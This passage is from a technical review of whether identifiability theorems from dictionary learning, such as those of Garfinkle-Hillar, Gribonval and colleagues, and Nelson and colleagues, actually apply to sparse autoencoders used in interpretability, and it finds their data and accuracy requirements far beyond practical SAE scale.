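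Garfinkle and Hillar build the grid only for k = √N, but 2-regular collections exist at other sizes. If each support is a point and each atom is a link between the two supports that contain it, the singleton intersection property requires only that no two points are joined by more than one link. For a million atoms and k = 100, about 21,000 supports are enough.

The theorem requires only that the atoms of A be linearly independent within the union of any two supports in the collection, not within every group of 2k atoms. For example, let A consist of five perpendicular atoms and a sixth that equals a₁ + a₃ + a₅. Codes with two active atoms are not always unique, since a₁ + a₃ equals a₆ − a₅. The theorem still recovers the dictionary if the data cover the six pairs of neighbours when the atoms are arranged in order around a ring. A few linearly dependent groups of 2k atoms therefore need not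 prevent recovery, although even one would violate restricted isometry.

### The data requirement

The ring has N supports, each of which needs (k − 1)·C(N,k) + 1 activations, for a total of

N(k − 1)·C(N,k) + N

This comes to about 10¹⁰² activations at the small reference size, 10⁴⁵² at the medium size and 10¹⁶⁵⁵ at the large size. Even at the small size, a trillion-token run would fall short by 90 orders of magnitude. The 2-regular collection has fewer supports, but this lowers the medium-size total only to about 10⁴⁵⁰.

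The requirement is so large because the pigeonhole argument must hold even for a dictionary B that scatters the activations as widely as possible. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that a probabilistic version could require less data. They compare it to the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely, although certainty takes hundreds. In their simulations with small hypergraphs, the probability of success approached one at a small fraction of the sample size needed to guarantee it.

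A small fraction of 10¹⁰² is still far too much, and the birthday effect is weak here. It saves a great deal when two items have to coincide, but the theorem needs k of them to coincide. If B assigned supports uniformly at random, the number of activations needed on each support would be roughly

(k!)^(1/k) × C(N,k)^((k−1)/k)

This lowers the requirement per support from 10⁹⁸ to 10⁹⁵ at the small size and from 10⁴⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁴¹ at the medium size.

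Limiting the number of supports that B uses would help far more. If B used only a million different supports, a million would replace C(N,k) in the argument. At the medium size, about 10⁸ activations on each of 21,000 supports would then be enough, or 2 × 10¹² in total, which is very large but not absurd. Garfinkle and Hillar say more generally that a practical amount of data is enough if the number of supports grows only polynomially. They leave open how many samples are necessary, so learning may require far fewer than the astronomical totals used in the proof.

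### How small the residual would have to be

The error constant has two parts. For atoms of length 1,

C₂ = (r + 1) / (1 − ξ)

C₁ = C₂√k / σ

The number ξ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how close the subspaces come to one another outside their intersections. If two subspaces contain nearly parallel directions that they do not share, ξ is close to 1 and their intersection is hard to locate. For random atoms at the medium size and a 2-regular collection, ξ is roughly 0.34, which raises C₂ from 3 to about 4.5.

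The number σ measures how close the activations on one support come to being linearly dependent. It is the shortest length that a linear combination of k activations on the same support can have when its squared coefficients sum to 1, taken over all groups of k activations and all supports in the collection. If the activations have length 1, σ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the activations in every group are perpendicular to each other.

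So C₁ is at least (r + 1)√k. With k = 100, that is 1,010 for the ring and 30 for a 2-regular collection.

The theorem also requires C₁ε to be below √((1 − μ)/2), which is at most 0.71. The limit is needed because the average of two perpendicular atoms is 0.71 away from each, so at that error one vector in B could replace both. ε is the distance between two reconstructions. If each can differ from the activation by a residual of up to η, ε can be as large as 2η, so the theorem applies only if η is below 0.71/(2C₁).

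The favourable value σ = 1 is impossible with as much data as the theorem requires. At the medium size, more than 10⁴⁴⁶ activations of length 1 would have to fit in one 100-dimensional subspace. A packing argument shows that two of them must lie within 0.00007 of each other, which makes σ at most 0.00005 and C₁ at least 600,000. The constant has to allow for this pair because the pigeonhole step does not control which k activations are grouped together.

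| Reference size | Largest residual, ring, σ = 1 | Largest residual, 2-regular, σ = 1 | Largest residual, 2-regular, with the required data | Relative error of the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0014 | 0.019 | 0.00009 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.00035 | 0.012 | 0.0000006 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 0.00000003 | 0.59 |

Even in the column with the loosest limits, an SAE must explain more than 99.9% of the squared length of every activation in the data set, whereas the published errors are averages. Guaranteeing the codes as well as the atoms requires a stricter limit. For a Gaussian dictionary of the medium size, the limit falls from 0.012 to about 0.0004.

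The theorem is therefore vacuous at SAE scale for two independent reasons. Nobody can collect the data it requires, and no SAE comes close to the accuracy it requires.

Nobody knows how many features a model has, so B may not have the same number of atoms as A. Under the theorem's conditions, B cannot have fewer, because a smaller dictionary could not fit the data so well. If B has more, each extra atom removes r − 1 atoms from the guarantee. With a 2-regular collection, B can be almost twice as large as A before the guarantee covers no atoms, but with the ring and k = 100 it can be only about 1% larger.

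### A local minimum near the true dictionary

Assuming a random model of the data avoids the need for a combinatorial number of samples. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) study the penalised loss that Wang and colleagues analysed, but with the dictionary also unknown. They give each activation the code that minimises this loss, whereas an SAE uses its encoder's output. They prove that the loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary under certain conditions.

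The guaranteed radius is below 0.15, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors of all the atoms. With a million atoms, the typical error of a single atom would be below 0.00015. But the theorem shows only that a minimum exists within this radius, and training may end in a different one.

The conditions on the dictionary are where SAE-scale numbers cause trouble. The Babel function μ₁(k) must be at most 1/4, and k must be at most N/(16(‖A‖ + 1)²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the dictionary can stretch any code. The third condition is

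E[x²] / (M·E|x|) > 84(‖A‖ + 1) · (k/N) · ‖AᵀA − I‖ / (1 − 2μ₁(k))

Here x is a single active coefficient, M is the maximum length of a code, and ‖AᵀA − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different atoms. The left side is at most 1. On the right, ‖A‖ is at least √(N/n), and the Welch argument gives a minimum for the sum of squared cosines. Together they give a lower bound on the right side for every dictionary of a given shape.

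| Reference size | Active features in use | Most allowed by the Babel condition | Most allowed by the stretching condition | Floor of the right side, k = 1 | Floor of the right side, k in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 7 | 23 | 9 | 362 |
| Medium | 100 | 16 | 226 | 22 | 2,227 |
| Large | 300 | 22 | 496 | 61 | 18,213 |

Even when each activation has a single active feature, the third condition requires a number that is at most 1 to exceed 9, 22 or 61, so no dictionary of these shapes can satisfy it. Gribonval and colleagues summarise the condition as a limit on dictionary size of order n². All three reference sizes are below n², but the constant of 84 rules them out. In 4,096 dimensions with k = 100, the theorem does not cover any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. The paper suggests that the limit on dictionary size is probably an artefact of using coherence in the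 proof, and mentions restricted isometry as a way to relax it.

The noise condition would not be met even if the atoms were perpendicular. Together, the paper's limits on the penalty and the noise require the residual to be shorter than a quarter of the smallest active coefficient. In a code of length 1 with k active features, the smallest coefficient is at most 1/√k, so the residual must be below 1/(4√k). This limit is 0.040, 0.025 and 0.014 at the three sizes, between a tenth and a fortieth of the actual errors.

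SAE codes also violate the random model, which requires the signs of different active coefficients to be uncorrelated, so that the product of two signs averages to zero. SAE codes have no negative entries, so that product is always 1. The model also draws supports uniformly at random, whereas features in text tend to occur together.

The theorem requires on the order of nN³ activations, with an unspecified constant. If the constant were 1, this would be 5 × 10¹³ activations at the small size and 5 × 10²¹ at the medium size. These totals grow polynomially and are much smaller than 10¹⁰² and 10⁴⁵², but the medium size is still infeasible.

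Other methods need less data but stricter sparsity. Gribonval and colleagues list an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that clusters activations and needs on the order of N log(nN) of them. At the medium size that is about 23 million, which any SAE training run could supply. However, the analysis assumes noiseless data, active coefficients of ±1, and a number of active features that grows no faster than n^(1/5). With a constant of 1, that allows five active features in 4,096 dimensions.

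### Exact data can remove the limit on sparsity

A more recent theorem shows how much of the difficulty comes from noise. Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, assume the data has no noise and factors exactly into a dictionary and codes. Over all such factorisations, they minimise a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients plus a measure of the dictionary's volume. If the codes are varied enough, every global minimum gives the true dictionary, up to the order, signs and scale of its atoms.

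For random supports and normally distributed coefficients, the theorem needs k to be below n, which holds at every reference size. Its probability of failure is at most

4 exp( (N/2) ln(N²/n) − T k²n/N³ )

where T is the number of activations. This becomes small once T exceeds

N⁴ ln(N²/n) / (2k²n)

At the small size, that is about 1.1 billion activations, roughly twice what Nelson and colleagues used. It is the only data requirement here that a real training run could meet while allowing the sparsity that the SAE uses. The medium size would need about 3 × 10¹⁷. (The paper's headline figure, of order (N²/n) log(N²/n), is far smaller at 5 × 10⁹, but it leaves out the dependence on k. The explicit bound reduces to it only if k is a fixed share of N.)

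The theorem guarantees recovery of the dictionary, but recovering the codes also requires a condition under which basis pursuit works. More importantly for SAEs, the theorem assumes there is no residual and doesn't bound how the dictionary error would grow with one. It also requires the coefficients to have random signs, which SAE codes do not have. Sun and Huang tested an algorithm on 200 signals in ten dimensions, each using five of 20 atoms, and recovered the dictionary almost exactly. They note that no known algorithm guarantees a global minimum of their objective, which also differs from the one SAEs minimise.

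### Using a dictionary that is slightly wrong

Suppose instead that someone has a dictionary Â close to the true dictionary A, and wants to know how much the remaining error E = Â − A affects the codes. This error acts as extra noise of length ‖Ex‖, which, unlike ordinary noise, depends on the code x.

Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, extend Candès's theorem on basis pursuit to this case. Their measure of the dictionary error, written τ here, takes the greatest factor by which E can stretch a code with 2k active atoms and divides it by the same factor for A. In the worst case, the error raises the restricted isometry constant from δ₂ₖ to

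(1 + δ₂ₖ)(1 + τ)² − 1

Candès's theorem needs this to stay below √2 − 1, so the condition on the true dictionary becomes

δ₂ₖ < √2 / (1 + τ)² − 1

Since δ₂ₖ cannot be negative, the condition cannot hold once τ reaches 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 0.19. Smaller errors also weaken the guarantee. In an example from the paper with δ₂ₖ = 0.1, a dictionary error of 5% raises the stability constant from 5.5 to 9.1.

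SAE researchers usually compare dictionaries one atom at a time, by cosine. Two unit atoms with cosine c are √(2(1 − c)) apart, so a cosine of 0.81, which is realistic for matched atoms from two training runs, means a distance of 0.62. The measure τ covers codes with one active atom as well as codes with several, so E must stretch some code by at least the largest single-atom distance. The proof of one of Herman and Strohmer's lemmas shows that their condition keeps this stretching factor below 0.19 in absolute terms. Every atom must therefore be within 0.19 of the true one, which means a cosine above 0.98.

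Comparing two runs gives only indirect information about the true dictionary, but it is enough to show a violation here. If matched atoms from two runs are 0.62 apart, the triangle inequality puts at least one of them 0.31 or more from the true atom, so at least one of the two dictionaries violates the condition. Both runs could satisfy it only if every matched pair had a cosine similarity above about 0.93.

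If the errors of different atoms are perpendicular, E stretches every code by 0.62, the same factor as for a single atom. But if the errors all point the same way, they add up, and 200 atoms with equal coefficients give a factor of 0.62 × √200 ≈ 8.7. This could happen if two runs treat a dominant direction in the activations differently.

The threshold of 0.19 belongs to basis pursuit, as the limit on δ₂ₖ did for a known dictionary. The basic bound extends to two dictionaries without it. If x and x′ are k-sparse codes in A and Â that both reconstruct an activation to within ε, then

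‖x − x′‖ ≤ (2ε + ‖Ex‖) / √(1 − δ̂₂ₖ)

where δ̂₂ₖ is the restricted isometry constant of Â. Take perfect isometry, codes about as long as the activation, and perpendicular atom errors of 0.62. The bound is then 1.44, 1.51 and 1.80 at the three reference sizes, compared with 0.82, 0.89 and 1.18 for a single dictionary. All three values are above 1.41, so the bound allows two runs to activate entirely different features even after someone has matched their atoms.

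Typical errors are much smaller than the theorem's bound. Herman and Strohmer ran basis pursuit on Gaussian dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, adding random errors of 1%, 5% and 10% to the dictionary and no other noise. With ten active atoms, the relative errors in the codes averaged 0.0097, 0.049 and 0.097, about the same as the dictionary errors. At 10%, the bound would be 0.89 even for a dictionary with perfect isometry, about nine times the observed error.

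### Theorems written for sparse autoencoders

The theorems above come from signal processing and leave out the encoder, but several recent results include it. One group covers only the supports that occur in the data. Others simplify the problem by assuming that features are almost never active.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Their theorem assumes that the activation contains no noise, that each true feature is inactive with probability S, independently of the others, and that the inner product of any two different atoms is zero or negative. Under these assumptions, as S approaches 1, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss. If the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features, the true dictionary is the only minimum up to reordering.

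That last requirement cannot hold at SAE scale. In n dimensions, at most 2n nonzero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. This limits a dictionary to 1,536 atoms at the small size, 8,192 at the medium size and 16,384 at the large size, and the dictionaries in use are much larger.

The sparsity assumption is also stronger than it looks, because the proof requires almost every activation with any active features to have exactly one. The average number of active features, N(1 − S), must therefore be small. At the medium size, an average of 100 features out of a million are active, so N(1 − S) is 100 even though S is 0.9999. If the features are independent, the chance of at most one being active is about 10⁻⁴².

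Cui and colleagues show how recovery can fail when more features are active. Suppose two features point in opposite directions with values 1.0 and 0.8, and a third, perpendicular to both, has value 0.5. The encoder returns 0.2, 0 and 0.5, even though the dictionary is exactly right. The second feature disappears, and a monitor that ranked features by strength would wrongly put the third first.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this analysis to transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from another's, and crosscoders, which learn features shared by several layers or models. They replace the sign condition with a limit on coherence and state that using the true feature directions in a ReLU encoder and decoder gives a loss of order μ², but their proof still assumes that inner products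 are zero or negative.

The constant matters a great deal here. Without biases, about half of the inactive atoms have a positive inner product with the activation and pass through the ReLU. Each contributes little, but for random atoms these contributions add up to N/(2n) times the activation. At the medium size, the reconstruction error would be about 128 times the length of the activation, whereas the zero code's error equals that length. The Welch bound also prevents us from fixing the estimate by letting μ shrink towards zero.

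Tang and colleagues also approximate the loss for S near 1 by keeping only the activations with one active feature and treating the rest as a correction of order (1 − S)². They regard this as effectively exact for real networks, but with an average of 100 active features, the correction covers nearly all of the data. It includes every pair of features, and there are about N²/2 pairs, so activations with two active features are about 50 times as common as those with one. Larger numbers of active features are more common still.

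A third analysis, *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, treats the codes separately from the dictionary. It gives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes, and finds that an SAE with the correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction can still get the codes wrong. The upper bound depends on coherence and sparsity, and the lower bound depends on how much the codes change when the SAE encodes its own reconstruction. The paper proposes a training penalty that reduces this change, and the penalty improved recovery on synthetic and real data.

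Tang and colleagues' most useful result for SAEs may be their proof that the simplified loss has local minima in which one atom represents two features, even when its global minimum recovers every feature. Suppose one atom's encoder responds to two features more strongly than any other atom's does. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, that atom is active for both, and its decoder converges to a weighted average of the two directions. The atom that should have represented the second feature is never active, so it receives no gradient and stays inactive. This solution resembles the one that Garfinkle and Hillar's accuracy condition has to exclude, in which a single vector stands in for two atoms.

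## Do trained dictionaries meet the conditions, at least on the inputs that occur?

The analysis so far has used random and ideal dictionaries in place of trained ones. A trained dictionary might be better than a random one if training spreads the atoms more evenly, or worse if it places some of them close together. The theorems also cover every combination of atoms, but a language model never produces most of them. A trained dictionary could therefore fail the conditions in general and still meet them on the combinations that occur.

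### Opposite atoms and near-duplicates

Trained dictionaries can have very high coherence. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained SAEs often contain pairs of atoms that are nearly opposite. Standard SAE codes have no negative entries, so an SAE needs two atoms to represent both directions along one axis. The cosine between these two atoms is close to −1, so if a dictionary contains even one such pair, the coherence and basis pursuit guarantees don't apply to any code with more than one active feature.

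The sign restriction that produces these pairs of atoms, a and −a, also makes them mostly harmless. The two atoms cancel only when one code activates both, which wastes two of its k places. If one code uses a and another uses −a, their reconstructions point in opposite directions, so they can't be confused. Coherence uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it counts this pair the same as a pair of duplicates.

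Pairs with a cosine close to +1 are a bigger problem, because a code can replace one atom with the other. Related features can push an SAE towards such pairs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports an experiment on synthetic data with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Nine were "children", each active only when its "parent" feature was active. In one version, all the true directions were perpendicular, but a ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE (which fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch) both learned child atoms that leaned towards the parents. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption.

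A short calculation shows why the data permit it. Let p be the direction of a parent feature, "animal", and c the perpendicular direction of its child, "dog". Let m = (p + c)/√2 be the direction halfway between them. Then

x₁p + x₂c = (x₁ − x₂)p + √2 x₂m

Both sides use two atoms, and the right side has no negative coefficient as long as x₁ is at least x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the right side needs only one atom, so training for sparsity favours m over c. But m has a cosine of 0.71 with p, the value at which Cai and Zhang's condition stops holding. Two children absorbed in this way have a cosine of 0.5 with each other.

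The true features in this example are perpendicular, so the high coherence comes from the training objective. The code also becomes misleading. On text about dogs, the "animal" atom has a coefficient of x₁ − x₂, which may be close to zero even though the text is about animals. In the experiment, the SAEs likewise underestimated a parent's coefficient whenever a child was active.

The experiment also tested the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the input from several nested parts of its code. It sometimes avoided absorption but introduced negative cosines between children of the same parent. Only an SAE with a sequential encoder recovered the perpendicular dictionary exactly. Every design did worse when the true cosines between siblings rose to 0.9.

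### Whole dictionaries against co-active atoms

The sequential design is called MP-SAE, after matching pursuit. Its encoder picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After each step the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just picked, so the encoder is unlikely to pick a similar atom next.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), compared MP-SAE with ordinary SAEs on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 atoms with ten active at once. It computed the Babel function, which adds up an atom's largest absolute cosines with other atoms, once for the whole dictionary and once for atoms that were active together. MP-SAE's dictionary was more coherent than those of the ordinary SAEs, but its co-active atoms were less coherent than theirs. The ordinary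 SAEs ranked in the same order on both measures, with ReLU the most coherent and TopK the least.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same pattern on four vision models, with 25 atoms per activation dimension. A dictionary's overall coherence can therefore be a poor guide to how similar the atoms that appear together are, and a dictionary that scores worse overall can have better-separated codes.

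The same paper plots the cosines between all pairs of atoms. For ordinary SAEs they cluster sharply around zero, while for MP-SAE they are more spread out. A dictionary can have a sharp peak at zero and still have a coherence close to 1. If the activation has 768 dimensions, a dictionary of this relative size has 19,200 atoms and about 184 million pairs, so a few thousand near-duplicates would be invisible in the plot.

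Low coherence among co-active atoms helps, but it does not guarantee a unique code. If the absolute cosines of each active atom with the others in the code sum to less than 1, the active atoms are linearly independent, so no other coefficients on those atoms give the same reconstruction. A different set of atoms still might, and ruling that out requires information about both sets together. For example, the ten atoms an SAE uses for an activation could be nearly perpendicular to one another, while ten other atoms, also nearly perpendicular to one another, fit the activation equally well.

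### When a check leaves its constant open

One can try to avoid the strict coherence threshold by checking only that k is below c/μ for some constant c. If c is about 1/2, this is the uniqueness theorem's condition. If c is larger, the check can't guarantee a unique code from μ alone, because in the simplex example two different codes produce the same signal just past the theorem's threshold.

If c is left unspecified, the check can't rule out any single dictionary, because every dictionary passes with a large enough c. For example, a random dictionary of the medium size has μ of about 0.12, so 100 active features pass if c is 13, which is 26 times the value the theorem supports. The claim that k may grow in proportion to 1/μ describes how the limit scales over a sequence of ever larger dictionaries, but it doesn't show that any particular one meets the condition.

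Replacing μ, the largest cosine, with a typical one is also misleading. At the medium size, the average absolute cosine between random atoms is 0.0125. Using this average would raise the apparent ceiling from 4 active features to 40, but the theorem gives no guarantee based on the average.

### A certificate test on trained SAEs

Mendoza-Smith tested explicit conditions on the trained dictionaries of expander SAEs, whose atoms each have only d nonzero entries. The activations came from Pythia-70M, with n = 512 and N = 4,096. The conditions depend on two properties of the dictionary.

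The first is how often atoms share positions. For a group of s atoms, the collision share is

1 − (number of distinct positions the group covers) / (ds)

and q(s) is its largest value over all groups of up to s atoms. The second is the flatness factor β, which is √d times the largest absolute entry in any atom. It equals 1 if all of an atom's nonzero entries have the same size, and it can be as large as √d if one entry dominates. The test uses two ratios:

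R₁ = 2β² q(2k)

R₂ = β² q(k + 1) (2k + 1)

If R₁ is below 1, every exact k-sparse code is unique. If R₂ is below 1, orthogonal matching pursuit, which recomputes all its coefficients after adding each atom, finds the active atoms of every exact k-sparse code.

Mendoza-Smith estimated q from 1,000 random groups, 30 greedy searches for groups with many collisions, and the atoms that overlap most with each atom. This method can only underestimate q, so a ratio above 1 shows that the condition fails. Both ratios were well above 1 for every trained SAE in the grid.

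At k = 64, a counting argument gives the same result before any training. If each atom has seven nonzero entries, the sparsest setting in the grid, then a random set of 314 of the 512 positions contains all seven entries for about 130 of the 4,096 atoms on average. Some group of 128 atoms therefore covers at most 314 positions, but the first condition requires more than 448. So R₁ is at least 1.3 even if every atom is perfectly flat. A similar count shows that R₂ is at least 48.

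| Nonzero entries per atom | R₁ at least | R₂ at least | Relative error of the trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 | 48 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 109 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 124 | 0.42 |

These lower limits hold for any choice of positions and any learned values, so the certificate's conditions cannot hold at k = 64 and it guarantees nothing there.

The SAEs nevertheless reconstruct activations fairly well. With seven entries per atom, replacing the activations with their reconstructions kept 82% of the predictive performance that the language model loses when the activations are set to zero. With 200 entries, it kept 90%. Orthogonal matching pursuit lowered the reconstruction error by a further 15 to 25% with the same dictionaries. Mendoza-Smith concludes that the certificates are loose at these sizes, but adds that their looseness does not guarantee recovery in any particular case.

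Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse code is unique, because it shows only that some sparse code fits. In one comparison with seven entries per atom, the trained encoder and a fast version of pursuit that selects all its atoms at once chose sets that overlapped by about 82%. Their relative errors were similar, at 0.570 and 0.546. So part of the active set depended on the encoder, even though the dictionary was fixed.

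This certificate still fails when only realistic groups of atoms are considered. Mendoza-Smith also measured collisions among atoms that were active together. With seven entries per atom and 64 active atoms, the median collision share was 0.36, slightly above the 0.33 expected for random groups. Uniqueness concerns two active sets at once, and 128 random atoms cover only about 424 positions, fewer than the 448 required, so even an ordinary pair of active sets fails the condition.

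### Isometry on observed supports

Nelson and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary SAEs, requiring restricted isometry only for combinations of atoms that the data can produce.

Let S be the set of atoms active in at least one of the codes for two independently drawn activations. The dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property at level δ if, with probability 1 over the two draws, decoding any code that uses only atoms in S multiplies its squared length by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The ordinary property requires this for every group of 2k atoms, not just for these unions.

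Restricting the property to inputs that occur removes nearly all the groups it ordinarily covers. At the small reference size there are about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 atoms, while 512 million training tokens form about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If the atoms were random and the supports did not depend on them, a standard concentration bound would put the smallest eigenvalue above about 0.127 for all these pairs with reasonable probability, compared with the earlier limit of 0.079 for every possible group. The basic bound on the distance between two codes would therefore improve from 2.9 to 2.3 times the length of the activation, which still allows codes with no atoms in common.

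Opposite atoms can break even the relaxed condition. An ordinary SAE may use an atom a for one input and −a for another, and then the union of the two supports contains both. Nelson and colleagues address this with an activation function called AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so that one atom can represent both directions.

### The measured statistic

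Finding δ would require the extreme eigenvalues for every observed pair, so Nelson and colleagues measure an average instead. If G is the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S, they compute

tr(G²)/|S| − 1

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and |S| is the number of atoms in S. For atoms of length 1, this equals the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. It also equals |S| − 1 times the average squared cosine within the group. Perpendicular atoms score zero.

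For each input, the measurement builds S from the 2k largest coefficients, in absolute value, in the encoder's output before all but k are set to zero, rather than from two inputs. This tends to select difficult groups, because the next k atoms are likely to resemble the k chosen ones. But those next k atoms may never form the support of an actual code, and the measurement does not cover every pair of supports that do occur.

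For random atoms, the expected score is (2k − 1)/n, or 79/768 = 0.103 at the small size. On synthetic data from a random dictionary, the trained SAEs scored between 0.098 and 0.106. On real activations the scores were higher:

| SAE | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (a vision model) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.163 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.159 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.132 | 0.137 |

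For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, 0.183 corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.048 within a group, compared with 0.036 for random atoms. The candidate atoms for representing an input are therefore more alike than random atoms. Allowing negative coefficients did not change the score on this model, so opposite atoms do not seem to be the main cause.

### Why the average is not enough

The paper's abstract states that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy the approximate isometry condition. The scores do not establish this, because the condition depends on the extreme eigenvalues and each score is an average over all the eigenvalues.

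A group made of 79 perpendicular atoms and an exact copy of one of them has a smallest eigenvalue of zero, because the original and the copy can cancel. Codes in this group can therefore be ambiguous. A typical random group of 80 atoms has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.46. Yet the group with the copy gets the better score, 2/80 = 0.025, which is about a quarter of the score for random atoms.

A group of 80 atoms must be linearly independent if its score is below 1/79, or 0.013. If the atoms were dependent, one eigenvalue would be zero, and because the eigenvalues must average 1, the score would be at least 1/79. The measured scores on Pythia-160M are 9 to 14 times this limit, and random atoms score 8 times the limit. By the Welch argument, the score averaged over all groups of 80 atoms is at least 0.084 for any dictionary of this shape, so only unusually favourable groups could score below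 0.013.

The excess over the random score is equally hard to interpret, because groups with the same score can differ in how well they separate codes. If all the atoms in an otherwise random group shared a slight component in one direction, giving them an average pairwise cosine of 0.033, the score would be about 0.18. The largest eigenvalue would be about 3.6, but the smallest would still be about 0.44, so different codes would remain almost as distinguishable as before. Three pairs of exact duplicates in a random group would also give a score of about 0.18, but the smallest eigenvalue would be zero, and some different codes would produce identical outputs.

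Suppose the penalised SAE's groups really do behave like typical random ones. With a smallest eigenvalue of 0.46 and the small reference size's unexplained fraction of 0.17, the basic bound is

2 × √0.17 / √0.46 ≈ 1.2

times the length of the activation. This is below 1.41, so it rules out codes of that length with no atom in common. But it is above 1, the error of the zero code, so it would not be informative as a bound on the error in a single code. It also describes a typical group, and the relaxed condition has to hold for every observed pair.

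### Penalising overlap during training

The second-to-last row of the table comes from adding the score to the training loss with a weight of 0.1. To avoid computing eigenvalues, Nelson and colleagues estimate the score from a random vector. They decode the vector with the atoms in S, take the inner product of the result with each of those atoms, and sum the squares of the inner products. The average of this sum over random vectors is tr(G²), and one random vector per input was enough.

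The penalty reduced the score on Pythia-160M from 0.183 to 0.114 while the unexplained fraction rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. Most of the extra similarity between competing atoms was therefore unnecessary for reconstruction. On DINOv2 the score fell less, from 0.159 to 0.130. Adding a multistep encoder, which revises the code over five steps, lowered the unexplained fraction on Pythia-160M to 0.148 but raised the score to 0.132.

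When Miller and colleagues increased their penalty on squared cosines, the measured overlap between atoms fell steadily, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so training alone does not seem to produce nearly perpendicular atoms.

Miller and colleagues applied their penalty to 1,024 of the 65,536 atoms, drawn at random for each step, so any given pair of near-duplicates was drawn together only about once in 4,100 steps. The isometry penalty acts mainly on atoms that respond to the same input, which are the ones likely to replace each other in a code.

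### The identifiability theorem and its constants

Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs have the same number of atoms, both satisfy the approximate isometry condition, and both reconstruct the data closely enough, then they nearly agree up to the order and sign of their atoms. Like Garfinkle and Hillar, they first match subspaces, then intersect them to isolate single atoms.

The theorem makes further assumptions about the data. For each atom, two observed supports must have only that atom in common. Any two atoms must also occur in a pair of disjoint supports. The activations must have bounded length, and the codes on each support must be spread over a region of positive k-dimensional volume.

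The "animal" and "dog" features violate the requirement about shared atoms. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, any two supports that contain "dog" also contain "animal". The assumption cannot simply be dropped, because the earlier calculation shows that an SAE can replace "dog" with the halfway direction and fit the same data. An atom that is active on every input would cause the same problem for every other atom.

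The theorem as stated leaves the size of the disagreement unspecified, but its proof gives explicit constants. If ε is the largest residual on any activation and activations have length at most 1, matched atoms differ by at most

2(1 + 2/α)η

and matched codes by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k (1 + 2/α) η (1 + ε)/(1 − δ)

where

α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and η = 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

The diversity constant ζ measures how different the codes on one support are. The proof takes k activations that share a support in each SAE, places their codes from the first SAE in a k × k matrix, and uses ζ as a lower limit on its smallest singular value. The residual must also satisfy

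ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k (α + 2))

In the most favourable case, the isometry is perfect (δ = 0) and ζ = 1, the largest possible value if codes have about the same norm as activations. The limit on the residual is then 1/(24√k), and the stability constant for the codes is about 12k + 2.

| Reference size | Largest residual allowed | Residual needed for a code bound below 1.41 | Stability constant | Relative error of the SAE |
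|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0066 | 0.0029 | 482 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.0042 | 0.0012 | 1,202 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.0024 | 0.0004 | 3,602 | 0.59 |

Even in this case, the small SAE's average error is about 60 times the permitted maximum. If δ is 0.75, as it is for a typical random group at the small size, that maximum falls to about 0.001. The theorem does not apply to the SAEs in the paper's own experiments, whatever their isometry scores, because their reconstruction error would be far too large even at a score of zero.

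The proof can guarantee only a ζ much smaller than 1, below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ at the small size. This is because, as in Garfinkle and Hillar's proof, the second SAE might scatter the activations on one support across all of its own possible supports, and the argument then needs k sufficiently different codes from one of the resulting fragments. A real SAE would probably use far fewer supports, so the true ζ could be much larger, but the table shows that even the best value would not be enough.

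The original proof did not account for this division among supports. Nelson and colleagues found the gap while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption provided varied codes on a support of the first SAE, but the proof needed varied codes that also shared a support in the second. They repaired the proof by replacing the original assumption with the volume assumption.

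A Lean proof now confirms the bounds on the atoms and codes, assuming that suitably varied codes exist within any large enough part of a support. The proof that the volume assumption implies this condition has not been checked in Lean. The formalization also showed that the bounds hold without two of the paper's assumptions, namely that any two atoms occur in disjoint supports and that each code has the best possible coefficients for its active atoms.

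### The same dictionary with different codes

The paper's impossibility theorem shows why a condition on the dictionary's geometry is needed even when the dictionary is agreed on. The proof constructs a dictionary for which every encoder has a competing encoder.

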